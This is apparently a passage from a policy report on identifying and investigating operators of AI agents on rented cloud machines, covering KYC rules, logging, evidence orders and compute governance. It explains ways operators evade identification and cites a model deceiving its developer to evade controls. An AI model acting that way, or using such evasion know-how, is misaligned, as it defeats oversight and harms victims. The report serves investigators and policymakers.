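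As of December 2026, Commerce seems neither to have finalised the proposed rule nor to have formally dropped it, so it binds nobody. The rule was at the final stage in Commerce's autumn 2024 list of planned rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). The same newsletter's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) does not mention it among the proposed, final or completed rules on the next list. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026), a summary of a later list by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not mention it even among the withdrawn rules, but the summary covers only trade matters.

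### What the rule would require

The rule would apply to any US person or company that offers infrastructure as a service, including American resellers but not the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The service must provide processing, storage, networks or other basic computing on which customers can run their own software. Free trials count, according to the full text in AGORA's public archive of AI laws and policies, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). This definition would cover the hospital's forty machines and probably most agent sandboxes, since they run customers' code. A model vendor that only answers model calls would probably be outside it.

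Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to collect:

- the customer's name, street address, email address and telephone number
- the places from which the customer will use the service
- details of the card, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet that pays for it
- for a company, the same information about its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it or has substantial control over it.

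The provider would also record the IP address, date and time of each login to manage the account. The Bureau left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

Each provider could choose whether to verify these details through documents, other methods or both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It would also need written procedures for customers it could not verify, including when to refuse an account and when to allow limited use under closer monitoring. It would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. AWS and Microsoft show customers only 90 days of control-plane logs. An investigator who began a year after an operation might therefore learn who had held the account but not which machines it had run, unless the provider had kept its own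 copy of the logs.

Another gap matters more to the hospital. The rule lists the IP addresses from which a customer manages the account, but not those the provider assigns to the customer's machines. The hospital's log contains only the machines' addresses, and the rule would let each provider decide how long, if at all, to keep records of who had used them.

The rule would exempt American customers once the provider had established that they and their beneficial owners were American. It would therefore not have covered OpenAI's agents or a waiting-times website run by an American company.

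Commerce could also order providers to refuse or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for people in a country that was the source of many attacks through American cloud services. Such an order would last up to a year unless renewed, and providers would have at least 180 days to comply. That is far too slow to stop one operation, though it might work against a reseller that served criminals for years. The reports on AI training would be due within 15 days, but they wouldn't cover someone who only runs an agent on an existing model.

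A provider that broke the rule could pay $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. A person who broke it wilfully could go to prison for up to 20 years.

Providers could avoid the identification duties by running an approved programme to deter abuse. They would look for red flags, such as suspicious documents or unusual activity, and respond with steps such as contacting the customer or suspending the account. Commerce would consider whether the provider helped investigators and worked with other providers to detect abuse when deciding whether to approve a programme. This may be the most useful part of the proposal for short-lived machines, because it deals with what happens after an account opens.

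### India and China

India went further in April 2022, when its national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued directions to data centres and providers of cloud services, virtual servers and virtual private networks (VPNs). The directions cover domestic as well as foreign customers.

| | US proposal of 2024 | India's directions of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Foreign | All |
| Name and contact details | Yes | Yes |
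| Payment details | Yes | Not listed |
| Company owners | Yes, from 25 per cent or with substantial control | Yes, the "ownership pattern" |
| Purpose of renting | Not listed | Yes |
| Addresses assigned to the customer | Not listed | Yes |
| How long providers keep the records | Two years after the account closes or was last used | Five years after the customer leaves |

The Indian list includes the IP addresses the hospital would need to trace and the dates of hire. Dates alone would not identify the right customer if an address passed to a new customer every few minutes. CERT-In's logging rule helps with this because it told companies to turn on logs for all their computer systems and keep them in India for 180 days. CERT-In also told them to synchronise their clocks with official time servers, which would reduce timing errors in the logs. A customer's stated purpose is less useful, since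 a thief can write "software testing" and so can an honest customer whose agent later goes wrong.

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to collect real identity details before they connect a user or register a domain name, and to refuse service to anyone who won't provide them. Chinese cloud companies make similar checks on people who rent servers. A Chinese provider may have a verified name for whoever rented a machine, but a hospital abroad that was attacked from that machine would need the Chinese authorities' help to get the name.

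### Identity checks attached to chips

The United States has some identification rules for cloud customers, which come from its export controls on advanced AI chips. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to treat it as a warning sign if a cloud company buying chips could not confirm that its customers were outside China, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025).

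A rule in the Federal Register (2026) made this more formal in January. It lets the Bureau consider exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, when previously it expected to refuse them. In return, the exporter must describe how the buyer checks its customers and prevents unauthorised remote use of the chips. The exporter must also list any intended cloud customers that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent company is headquartered there.

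Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy such chips could often rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A new rule narrows that exception. Its aim, according to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

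The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips will go to a data centre providing a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip capacity. Reaching it would take more than 570 of the most powerful chips that qualify for case-by-case review under the January rule. Data centres and exporters have to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

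None of this would help the hospital, because its forty visitors needed no advanced chips and the export rules mainly concern a company's nationality. The rules could produce good records about a Chinese company that rents a thousand chips in Malaysia but none about a fraudster who rents a few ordinary servers.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had proposed a broader version of this idea in their 2023 paper *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Providers would verify customers who rented enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI models, and would report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than export controls, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while an exported chip is hard to recall.

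Egan and Heim's scheme takes its name from banking. A bank identifies everyone who opens an account, however little they deposit, and then looks for suspicious payments, but under this scheme a cloud provider would scrutinize only the customers who use the most computing. This would keep costs down, but it would also miss almost everyone running agents on small, short-lived machines, because the scheme was designed for a different danger.

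### How an operator could still stay anonymous

Suppose the American proposal had been in force when the hospital's visitor opened an account from abroad. The provider would have the visitor's name if it was a company with no reason to hide its identity, but a thief could have avoided giving a real name in several ways.

A thief using a stolen card would have to match it to a name and address that the provider had checked. A thief who had bought only the card number would probably fail, but one who had also bought the victim's personal details might pass, and the provider's file would then describe the wrong person completely and convincingly. The red-flag programme is meant to catch some of these cases by taking reports from victims of identity theft and letting providers restrict which forms of payment they accept. But victims often learn of a theft only when the bill arrives.

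Someone who steals an account avoids the identity check, because the real owner has already passed it. For these cases, the proposal relies on the log of who managed the account, when and from where. A login from an unfamiliar country could prompt the provider to suspend the account, and the log could later help separate the owner's instructions from the thief's. But an agent that needs the machines for only ten minutes may finish before anyone looks at the login alert.

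False documents are a problem for any check done online. The rule would require each provider to explain how it decides whether a document is valid, and would let it use other evidence. The Bureau also asked whether to accept digital identification, which may be harder to forge than a photograph of a passport. Accepting it would help most with customers from countries that issue it and let foreign companies check it.

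A shell company, which has no real business, can hide the person behind it. The proposal would require providers to identify a company's beneficial owners, but five people with 20 per cent each would all fall below the ownership threshold. The provider would then have to identify them only if they had "substantial control", and the Bureau was still asking for comments on what that meant. A foreign operator could hide more effectively by using an American company and an American willing to pose as its owner. Providers would have to make reasonable enquiries about anyone who claimed to be American, but a real citizen with real documents could well satisfy them.

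The proposal is meant to make it harder for customers to hide behind resellers. An American provider would have to make each foreign reseller run its own identification programme and send Commerce a yearly certification about it. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed a failing, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. However, the Bureau describes a foreign reseller as someone with an account at a US provider. A company that bought from that reseller and resold the machines might not count as one, so it could escape the duty to identify its own customers.

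Free trials attract abusers because there may be no payment to trace. The proposal covers these trials, but a full identity check would defeat much of their purpose, which is to let people start quickly. A provider could let customers start with tight limits while it checks their identity, much as AWS already limits new accounts.

None of these measures reaches a provider in a country without such a rule. Supporters of the proposal generally look to international agreement to solve this. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommended delaying the AI-training reports until American allies had agreed to similar rules. The same reasoning applies to customer checks, because a criminal can rent an ordinary server almost anywhere. Allied rules would leave criminals fewer countries to choose from, but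 the police in those countries would probably be unhelpful.

If the thief works through a hijacked intermediate host, the provider will have accurate details of another victim, as Modal did in the Hugging Face case. The Bureau saw some value even in this, arguing that the way attackers now rent machines makes it harder for the government to find and help victims. With a verified phone number, a provider could reach the machine's owner while the intruder was still there, and the owner could save the memory and disk before the machine disappeared.

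The proposal would therefore work best on foreign operators who rent machines directly from an American company and don't expect a serious investigation. Frkoo, the careless criminal with ten rented Amazon machines, may have been such an operator.

### The dispute over scope and cost

Cloud companies opposed the proposal. In comments to Commerce, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, data centres and domain registrars, argued that nobody could tell which services it covered. The definition depends on whether customers can run software that is "not predefined", but the rule leaves that phrase undefined. A broad reading could include a blogging platform or online storage.

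The Bureau had added to the confusion by naming content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to readers, as an example of a covered service. The Coalition replied that customers can't run software on these networks in any meaningful way. That is a fair description of the basic service, but some providers now also run customers' code on their networks. The intruder whom Sysdig recorded in May 2026 sent requests through one such service, Cloudflare Workers. Exempting these companies as a group would leave out a service that attackers already use. It would be better to judge each service by whether it lets customers run their own code.

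The Coalition also doubted that the exemption for Americans would mean much in practice. A provider can't know that a customer is American without checking, and the threat of prison would encourage it to check everyone thoroughly. The Bureau's documents are unclear on this. The explanation accompanying the rule says providers would collect the basic information from all prospective customers, while the rule itself requires the full list only for foreign ones.

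The two sides were furthest apart on cost. The Coalition says Commerce expected each customer review to take 20 minutes and cost $39. It contrasts this with a 2022 survey of banks in which a review took between 31 and 210 days and cost between $500 and $4,500. The comparison probably exaggerates the burden. A review that takes 31 days to finish doesn't require 31 days of work, and a bank investigating the source of a large corporate client's money has more to do than a hosting company checking a name and address. The survey also came from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews.

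But even a $39 check would probably cost far more than renting forty small machines for ten minutes. A large provider could treat the $39 as the cost of winning a long-term customer. Smaller providers, which make up most of the Coalition's membership, might stop offering cheap or short rentals to foreigners. The proposal would let resellers adopt their supplier's identification programme instead of designing their own, but they would still have to carry out the checks.

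The Coalition's other main argument was that the rule would not work. It cited a September 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president, that found customer identification "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers. The committee assessed a version that included national identity information, which the Bureau later dropped, so the finding does not apply exactly to the 2024 proposal. Dropping it hardly strengthens the proposal, though, because this information is among the harder details to fake. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, shared the government's goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but it also expected the rule to be ineffective, make American providers less competitive and create privacy risks.

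The Coalition wanted Commerce to withdraw the rule and develop the abuse-deterrence programmes with industry first. The Bureau was already offering to exempt providers that ran a good enough programme, so the two sides disagreed mainly about how to treat providers that didn't.

Supporters accepted that identification would miss some attackers. Feldgoise and Dohmen called it an important step "despite its limitations", and most commenters in 2021 favoured verifying customers, although many worried about the cost. The Bureau argued that many providers already collected most of the information and that the rule would bring the rest up to the same level. If so, the rule would add little to the costs of providers that already collect it, or to what investigators can get from them. Most of the benefit would come from providers and resellers that now ask for almost nothing, which careful criminals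 are likely to be using.

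## What must be logged, and how do investigators get the records in time?

Even a provider that has checked its customer's passport can help the hospital only if a record links that customer to one of the forty machines, and an investigator has to reach the company holding that record before the company deletes it. Current laws do little to ensure that the record exists, but they offer several ways to obtain it, which take from eight hours to most of a year.

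### Who has to keep logs

The EU's AI Act applies its main logging requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can spot risks and monitor the systems' operation. The article lists exact log contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must show, for example, when each use began and ended.

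Companies that supply high-risk systems must keep these logs for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for operators that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control.

None of this applies yet, because an amendment passed in July 2026 postponed the rules, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. Under the amended *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as machinery. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to technical standards that were not ready.

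Most of the agents described so far would fall outside these rules even after 2027, because the classification depends mainly on what a system is for. An agent that collects hospital waiting times is not high-risk, and a thief would ignore the rules. The duty would apply to a bank whose agent runs in rented containers and assesses loan applications, but the bank could argue that records held only by the model vendor or the sandbox company were not under its control.

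Keeping logs also doesn't guarantee that anyone can use them. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identities of people applying for consumer credit. The agents' tool calls were logged, but nobody could trace them to the decisions they had contributed to. In such a system, one agent fetches documents, another interprets them and a third combines the results, so much of the useful evidence is in the messages between agents. The paper recommends tying every step to a single case identifier. Article 12 doesn't require one, and US guidance on how banks should manage their models, revised in April 2026, leaves out agents.

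The broadest American logging duty applies to the federal government. In memorandum M-21-31, issued in 2021, the White House budget office told agencies to keep most logs for 12 months in searchable form and another 18 months in cheaper storage. Entries must include accurate times and the addresses at both ends of a connection. The hospital would have to keep such logs if it belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, but not if it were private. The company that rented out the forty machines would have to keep them only if it had agreed to do so in a government contract.

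### Who has to report an incident

Several newer laws require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports of between 2 and 15 days, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

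| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must do | Would it reach an agent on a rented machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems | Keep event logs for at least six months | Only if the agent's purpose is high-risk |
| M-21-31 | US federal agencies | Keep most logs for 30 months in total | Only if an agency is the operator or the victim |
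| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Report within 15 days or 24 hours | Only if their model is involved and the incident is grave enough |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Report within 72 hours | As for SB 53 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Report without undue delay | Only if their model is involved in a serious incident |

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly, and most kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and it began in a test of hacking ability, so it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report it under SB 53. Any report would have gone to the state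 of California, not to Hugging Face.

Reporting duties might still have helped in that case, because having to decide what was reportable would have given the company a reason to get its June alerts to the people who would understand them. They would not help the hospital, since a developer can report only what it knows about. No rule in the table requires a compute provider to record which customer had which address. India's logging rule comes closest, because it applies directly to cloud providers.

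### Making a log hard to alter

An operator who keeps a log can usually edit it, but a hash chain makes edits detectable. Each entry gets a code calculated from its content and the previous entry's code, so changing an entry also changes every code after it.

Real systems use hash functions that are impractical to work out by hand, but a toy rule shows the principle. The rule multiplies the previous code by 10, adds the number in the new entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new code. The chain starts at 0.

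| Entry | Calculation | Code | Code if someone changes 30 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00, opened 12 pages | 0 × 10 + 12 = 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 14:03, tried 30 passwords | 12 × 10 + 30 = 150 | 53 | 26 |
| 14:07, opened 5 pages | 53 × 10 + 5 = 535 | 50 | 71 |

If the operator later claims that the agent tried only 3 passwords, the final code is 71 instead of 50. This exposes the change only if someone else has a copy of the original code. Otherwise the operator can recalculate the whole chain and present it as the original. With the toy rule, a forger could also change the last entry to 81 pages, which brings the final code back to 50. A good hash function makes it practically impossible to find such a substitute.

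A short-lived machine has to send its codes elsewhere along with its log entries. If it sends its latest code to an outside company every minute, for example, an intruder who takes over the machine can rewrite entries made since the last code was sent, but changing any earlier entry will leave a mismatch with the codes already sent.

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the machine wrote it, or that every action produced an entry. If the agent tried 30 passwords but the log recorded only 3 from the start, every code in the chain will still be correct. A chain would also have preserved the false results in OpenAI's transcripts. To check whether a log is true and complete, an investigator needs a log that someone else kept, such as the hospital's own record of 30 failed logins.

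### Asking for records inside the United States

The fastest way to get a record is for the company to hand it over. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence by talking to each other, without a court order. But a company can refuse or ignore a voluntary request.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act allows a provider to give a customer's account records, though not the contents of their communications, to a private party such as the hospital. The provider may give the same records to the American police only if they have legal papers or an exception applies, such as an emergency. Most providers would probably still refuse the hospital's request, because they have promised their customers privacy. The hospital could then sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for permission to demand the name from the provider.

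The police can start with a preservation request, which needs no judge. The provider must then keep its existing records for 90 days, and the police can renew the request for another 90. The request can't make the provider start logging or bring back anything already deleted.

To see the records, the police need at least a subpoena, which is enough for a customer's name, payment details, session times and any temporarily assigned network address. The hospital's case depends on this information. Other account records generally require a court order. Stored content, such as a disk snapshot, generally requires a warrant, for which a judge must find probable cause. The Act sets no general deadline for the provider's answer, so each demand includes its own.

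### When the company is abroad

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a company subject to American jurisdiction must produce data it controls even if the data is stored in another country. The Act also lets the United States sign agreements, as it has with Britain and Australia, under which each country's authorities can send orders directly to companies in the other. The agreements set no common deadline, but a British order normally gives the company seven days.

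Without an agreement of this kind, investigators traditionally use mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain the evidence under its own law. The European Commission's *E-evidence* puts the average time at ten months. Within the EU, a European Investigation Order serves a similar purpose and takes up to 120 days.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, addresses the risk that records will disappear before a formal request arrives. Its members run 24-hour contact points, and one member can ask another to have data preserved quickly. The data must then be kept for at least 60 days to allow time for the formal request. If the receiving country finds that a provider in a third country helped carry the traffic, it must quickly disclose enough to identify that provider. This is useful when an intruder works through an intermediate host, but it may not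 help with a reseller, because a reseller rents out the machine without carrying any of the traffic.

Some courts have applied domestic orders directly to foreign companies. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together, has published case studies of Belgian rulings involving Yahoo! and Skype that relied on the Convention's article on production orders. A further protocol, which the Council of Europe adopted in November 2021, would let police ask a foreign company directly for a subscriber's details. The company would have 30 days to answer before the police could turn to its government. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect and would apply only between countries that have ratified it.

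### Europe's new orders

Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one member state send orders directly to a company's representative in another. A European Production Order requires the company to hand over data within 10 days, or within eight hours in an emergency. A European Preservation Order requires it to keep data for 60 days, which the authority can extend by 30. A company that fails to comply can face a penalty of up to 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026).

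An emergency means an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, including one caused by disrupting critical infrastructure. Ransomware that shuts down a hospital's wards could qualify, but ten minutes of odd requests to the hospital's website almost certainly would not.

The Regulation suits the hospital's problem well in one respect, because its full text, reproduced by Lexaris, has a separate category for IP addresses, source ports and times sought solely to identify a user. A public prosecutor can order these for any crime, along with the subscriber's name and payment details. Orders for other traffic data or any content require a judge, and the crime must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, though attacks on computer systems are exempt from that threshold. A prosecutor could therefore ask who rented the forty machines, but would need a judge to obtain the agent's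 conversations with its model.

The orders normally go to whichever company decides how and why the data is used. For flow records in a cloud account, that is usually the customer, who here is the suspect. The Regulation lets the authority go directly to the cloud provider when asking the customer could harm the investigation. The authority can also ask the provider not to tell the customer.

The orders have several gaps. They are available only in criminal proceedings, so the hospital has to persuade the police to act. They cover only data connected with a service offered in the EU, which would probably leave out an operator's internal records, such as OpenAI's transcripts of its own tests. A company that processes data for its users is covered only if storage is "a defining component" of the service. The recitals list cloud hosting as an example, but a sandbox company could argue that its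 product exists to run code and then delete everything. A European court might well reject that argument, and the company may also fall under the Regulation's separate category for services that assign internet addresses. The American Act has no storage condition, because it covers processing too.

American law is another obstacle. HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today*, from a company that handles electronic evidence for lawyers, notes that the Stored Communications Act generally bars American providers from disclosing content to foreign authorities. The EU and the United States were still negotiating an agreement to remove this barrier. Until they reach one, a provider can object within 10 days that an order conflicts with American law, which suspends the order while a court reviews it. The bar doesn't cover account records, so a European prosecutor might get the name on the account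 within days but wait months for the instructions that show what the operator wanted.

Some member states were also not ready. By late July, according to HaystackID, 11 of the 27 had adopted the national laws needed for companies to name a representative, and 10 had published nothing. Salgado and colleagues warned that authorities might not know where to send an order. Even so, Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026) reported in September that the first requests had gone out. Eurojust's *European Judicial Cybercrime Network holds 21st plenary meeting on digital evidence* (2026) reports that in late November prosecutors discussed how to adapt to the new rules.

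### A race against deletion

Suppose the hospital is in Sweden and the forty machines connected to it on day 0. Investigators would have to trace the operator through three companies. An Irish compute provider owns the machines, but the account belongs to a German reseller. The reseller's customer logged in from a server rented from an Italian company, which knows who rented it. All four countries had adopted their national laws by July, so this is close to the best case for the new orders.

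Each company deletes its records after 30 days. The hospital discovers the intrusion on day 12, which leaves 18 days to get the records. Investigators in Sweden don't yet know that the German and Italian companies are involved, because they learn of each company only from the previous one's answer.

With European Production Orders, the Irish company has until day 22 to answer. The order to the German company goes out that day, and the company must preserve its records as soon as the order arrives. It answers by day 32. The order then goes to the Italian company, which deleted its records two days earlier. Under the text published by the Austrian Parliament (2023), a company need not comply if it lawfully deleted the data before the order arrived. None of the companies has broken a rule, but investigators can trace the operation only as far as a server in Italy, with no name attached to it.

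The next table applies the same reasoning to the other routes, as if each were available for all three companies, assuming that every company takes the full time allowed and the police send each request as soon as they can. The figures for voluntary answers and American orders are invented because neither has a fixed time limit.

| Route | Time for each answer | Second company asked | Third company asked | Who has already deleted the records? |
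|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary sharing | 2 days | Day 14 | Day 16 | Nobody, but any company can refuse |
| European order, emergency | 8 hours | Day 12 | Day 13 | Nobody |
| British order under a CLOUD Act agreement | 7 days | Day 19 | Day 26 | Nobody |
| European order, ordinary | 10 days | Day 22 | Day 32 | The third company |
| American subpoena or order | 14 days | Day 26 | Day 40 | The third company |
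| Budapest protocol | 30 days | Day 42 | Day 72 | The second and third |
| European Investigation Order | 120 days | Day 132 | Day 252 | The second and third |
| Mutual legal assistance | 10 months | Day 316 | Day 620 | The second and third |

For the three slowest routes, the table assumes that the police also had the first company preserve its records on day 12. Otherwise, that company would have no records left either. The British row is also optimistic, because no set of agreements lets British police send such orders to three countries.

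The ordinary European order narrowly fails, so small changes in timing matter. If the first two companies took eight days each, the third order would arrive on day 28, in time. But the authority might also lose time by filling in a form badly. When a company reports that an order is incomplete, the authority has five days to respond, according to EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*. Preparing and translating three orders would take time too.

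### Asking everyone at once

If the police could send preservation orders to all three companies on day 12, the records would be safe until day 72, or day 102 with an extension. The police could then send the three production orders one after another and receive the last answer by day 42. Eurojust offers to coordinate such simultaneous requests.

On day 12 the police know only about the Irish company. They could write to every large reseller and hosting company in Europe, but each would need something to search for. The hospital has the machines' addresses and the times of the requests. The Irish company can look those up, and the German reseller may be able to if it recorded which addresses its customers' machines used. The Italian company can't, because its server never contacted the hospital. An order must also be necessary and proportionate, which is hard to argue for a company chosen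 at random.

Asking every vendor at once works better when they can all search for the same clue. If the hospital had put a unique code in its web pages, the police could have asked every major model vendor on day 12 to preserve any session containing that code, and most vendors would have found nothing to preserve.

For a chain of companies, a better method is to first ask each company only for the name of the next. Companies have up to ten days to answer, but looking up whose account a machine belonged to may take only minutes. If the Irish and German companies each gave a name within a day, orders would have reached all three companies by day 14, and the full answers would be due by day 24. The Budapest Convention already uses this method for companies that carry traffic. Extending it to resellers and account holders would probably help investigations of short-lived machines more than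 shortening the ten-day limit would.

Keeping records for longer would also help, and the fourth column of the table shows how long they would need to be kept. The third company's records have to survive until the police ask for them, which in this example means 32 days for ordinary European orders, 252 days for European Investigation Orders and 620 days for mutual legal assistance. The AI Act's six months would be enough for only the first. The 30 months in M-21-31 would cover all three, but the EU's highest court has repeatedly ruled against making communications companies keep everyone's traffic data in case it is needed later.

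## Could compute governance catch agent operations?

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centres it runs on, for example by controlling who can buy chips or by making data centres report how customers use them. Its designers had the training of very large models in mind, and their thresholds are thousands of times too high to detect even a big operation by agents. So although every agent has to run on some hardware, these rules don't offer a way to catch the hospital's visitor without relying on honest paperwork.

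### Why regulate chips?

Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the case for compute governance in their 2024 paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but an advanced chip is a physical object that governments can count and keep from particular buyers. Only a few companies design the leading AI chips, and one company in Taiwan makes most of them. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips for weeks or months, which is hard to hide. A government could therefore watch only a small number of data centres, and the paper recommends exempting small-scale computing.

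*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) accepts that computing power is only an indirect measure of risk. It still prefers this measure to tests of finished models, because regulators can measure computing power before a model exists and tests may miss dangers nobody thought to look for.

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues proposed four roles for compute providers in their 2024 paper *Governing Through the Cloud*. As securers, they protect customers' models from theft. As record keepers, they track who uses how much computing power and give the government the records it is entitled to. As verifiers, they check what customers say they are doing, and as enforcers, they cut off those who break the rules. Record keeping would help the hospital most, since only the provider can match a machine to an account. Enforcement would also help, because suspending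 the account would prevent it from launching the next forty machines.

Later proposals mostly kept the focus on training. For example, according to the text archived by AGORA, the reporting duty in the American rule proposed in 2024 covers models that could help find software flaws or direct a cyber operation remotely, but it applies only to training them.

Al Ramiah and colleagues go much further. They want a worldwide system that could halt dangerous training runs, with a global registry of chips, checks on buyers, production limits and hardware that caps computation. Some of their measures, such as hardware locks that restrict which models can be deployed, might also affect agents. Most would not, because the aim is to stop dangerous models from being trained.

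### How much computing does an operation need?

A model performs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter every time it processes a token. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If a thousand agents use ten million tokens each, the total is:

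1,000 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10²¹ operations

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is 50,000 times the estimate. The EU's threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models is 10²⁵, or 5,000 times the estimate. The estimate leaves out some of the computation for processing long texts, which could multiply the total several times, but not by thousands.

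A thousand agents would be a large operation by the standards of 2026, since about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but they could run on modest hardware. A server with eight advanced chips has a theoretical top speed of about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At a fifth of that speed, it could do all the agents' work in about two weeks. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁰ operations a second, 12,500 times the server's top speed, as a typical threshold for regulating a whole cluster of chips.

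These figures cover only the model. The hospital's forty machines ran the agent's tools, which need ordinary processors rather than AI chips, so a chip registry would not include those machines.

### What a provider could notice

Heim and colleagues argue that providers can learn a workload's type and how much computing it uses without reading the customer's data. Training keeps many chips busy and synchronized for long periods, with heavy traffic between them. Inference, or running a finished model, tends to rise and fall with demand and needs less communication between servers.

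Knowing that a customer is running a model doesn't show what the model is for. An agent collecting waiting times and an agent looking for patient records could produce the same pattern of chip use. Activity on the forty machines would be even less informative, because it would look like that of any program that fetches web pages.

Published research addresses the easier problem of classifying jobs that users have no reason to disguise. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang and colleagues, 2022) provides labelled monitoring logs of researchers' jobs on a university computing cluster, so that others can try to identify the kind of neural network each job involved. There seem to be no published error rates for distinguishing criminals' agents from honest customers' agents by how they use a cloud.

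A detector with low error rates could still be wrong about most of the sandboxes it flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider starts a million sandboxes a day and customers misuse 100 of them. If a detector catches 95 per cent of the misused sandboxes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it will find 95 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so more than 99 per cent of its flags will be wrong. A provider could reasonably use such a flag to decide which logs to keep for longer, but not to suspend accounts.

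Usage patterns are more informative when they are unusual for the customer. If a company that has only rented web servers suddenly starts running AI chips around the clock, someone may have broken into its account. Google suspects a China-linked group of using victims' cloud systems this way. An alert would at first lead to another victim, but it could reach that victim while the intruder's model, files and instructions were still on the machine.

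A provider can limit how fast customers create machines without judging what the machines are for. If a new account could start only one machine a minute, the hospital's visitor would need 39 minutes to launch all forty. Because each machine lasted ten minutes, only about ten would run at once. The provider's control-plane log can take up to 20 minutes to show an event, so the first machines would appear in it before the last had started.

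Such a limit would annoy honest customers, since a software company may want hundreds of machines at once to test its code. Applying it only to new accounts, as AWS does with its looser limits, avoids most of this inconvenience. But someone who steals an established account also gets that account's higher limits.

An operator could get around a limit by opening many accounts, so providers would also need to look for accounts that belong together. These might share a payment card, a login IP address or a creation time, or they might all upload the same program, which a provider can detect by comparing hashes without reading the code. None of these signs is conclusive, because students in one building may share an IP address and thousands of customers may use the same popular agent software. Several rare matches together would be much stronger evidence. But a provider can compare only its own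 accounts, so an operator who uses four providers may look like four unrelated customers.

### Proving what a machine ran

Confidential computing takes a different approach. The processor encrypts a machine's memory so that even the provider can't read it. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software the machine started with. The process has four steps:

1. The processor calculates a hash of the software as it loads.
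2. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The customer sends the signed hash to whoever needs proof.
4. The recipient checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved programs.

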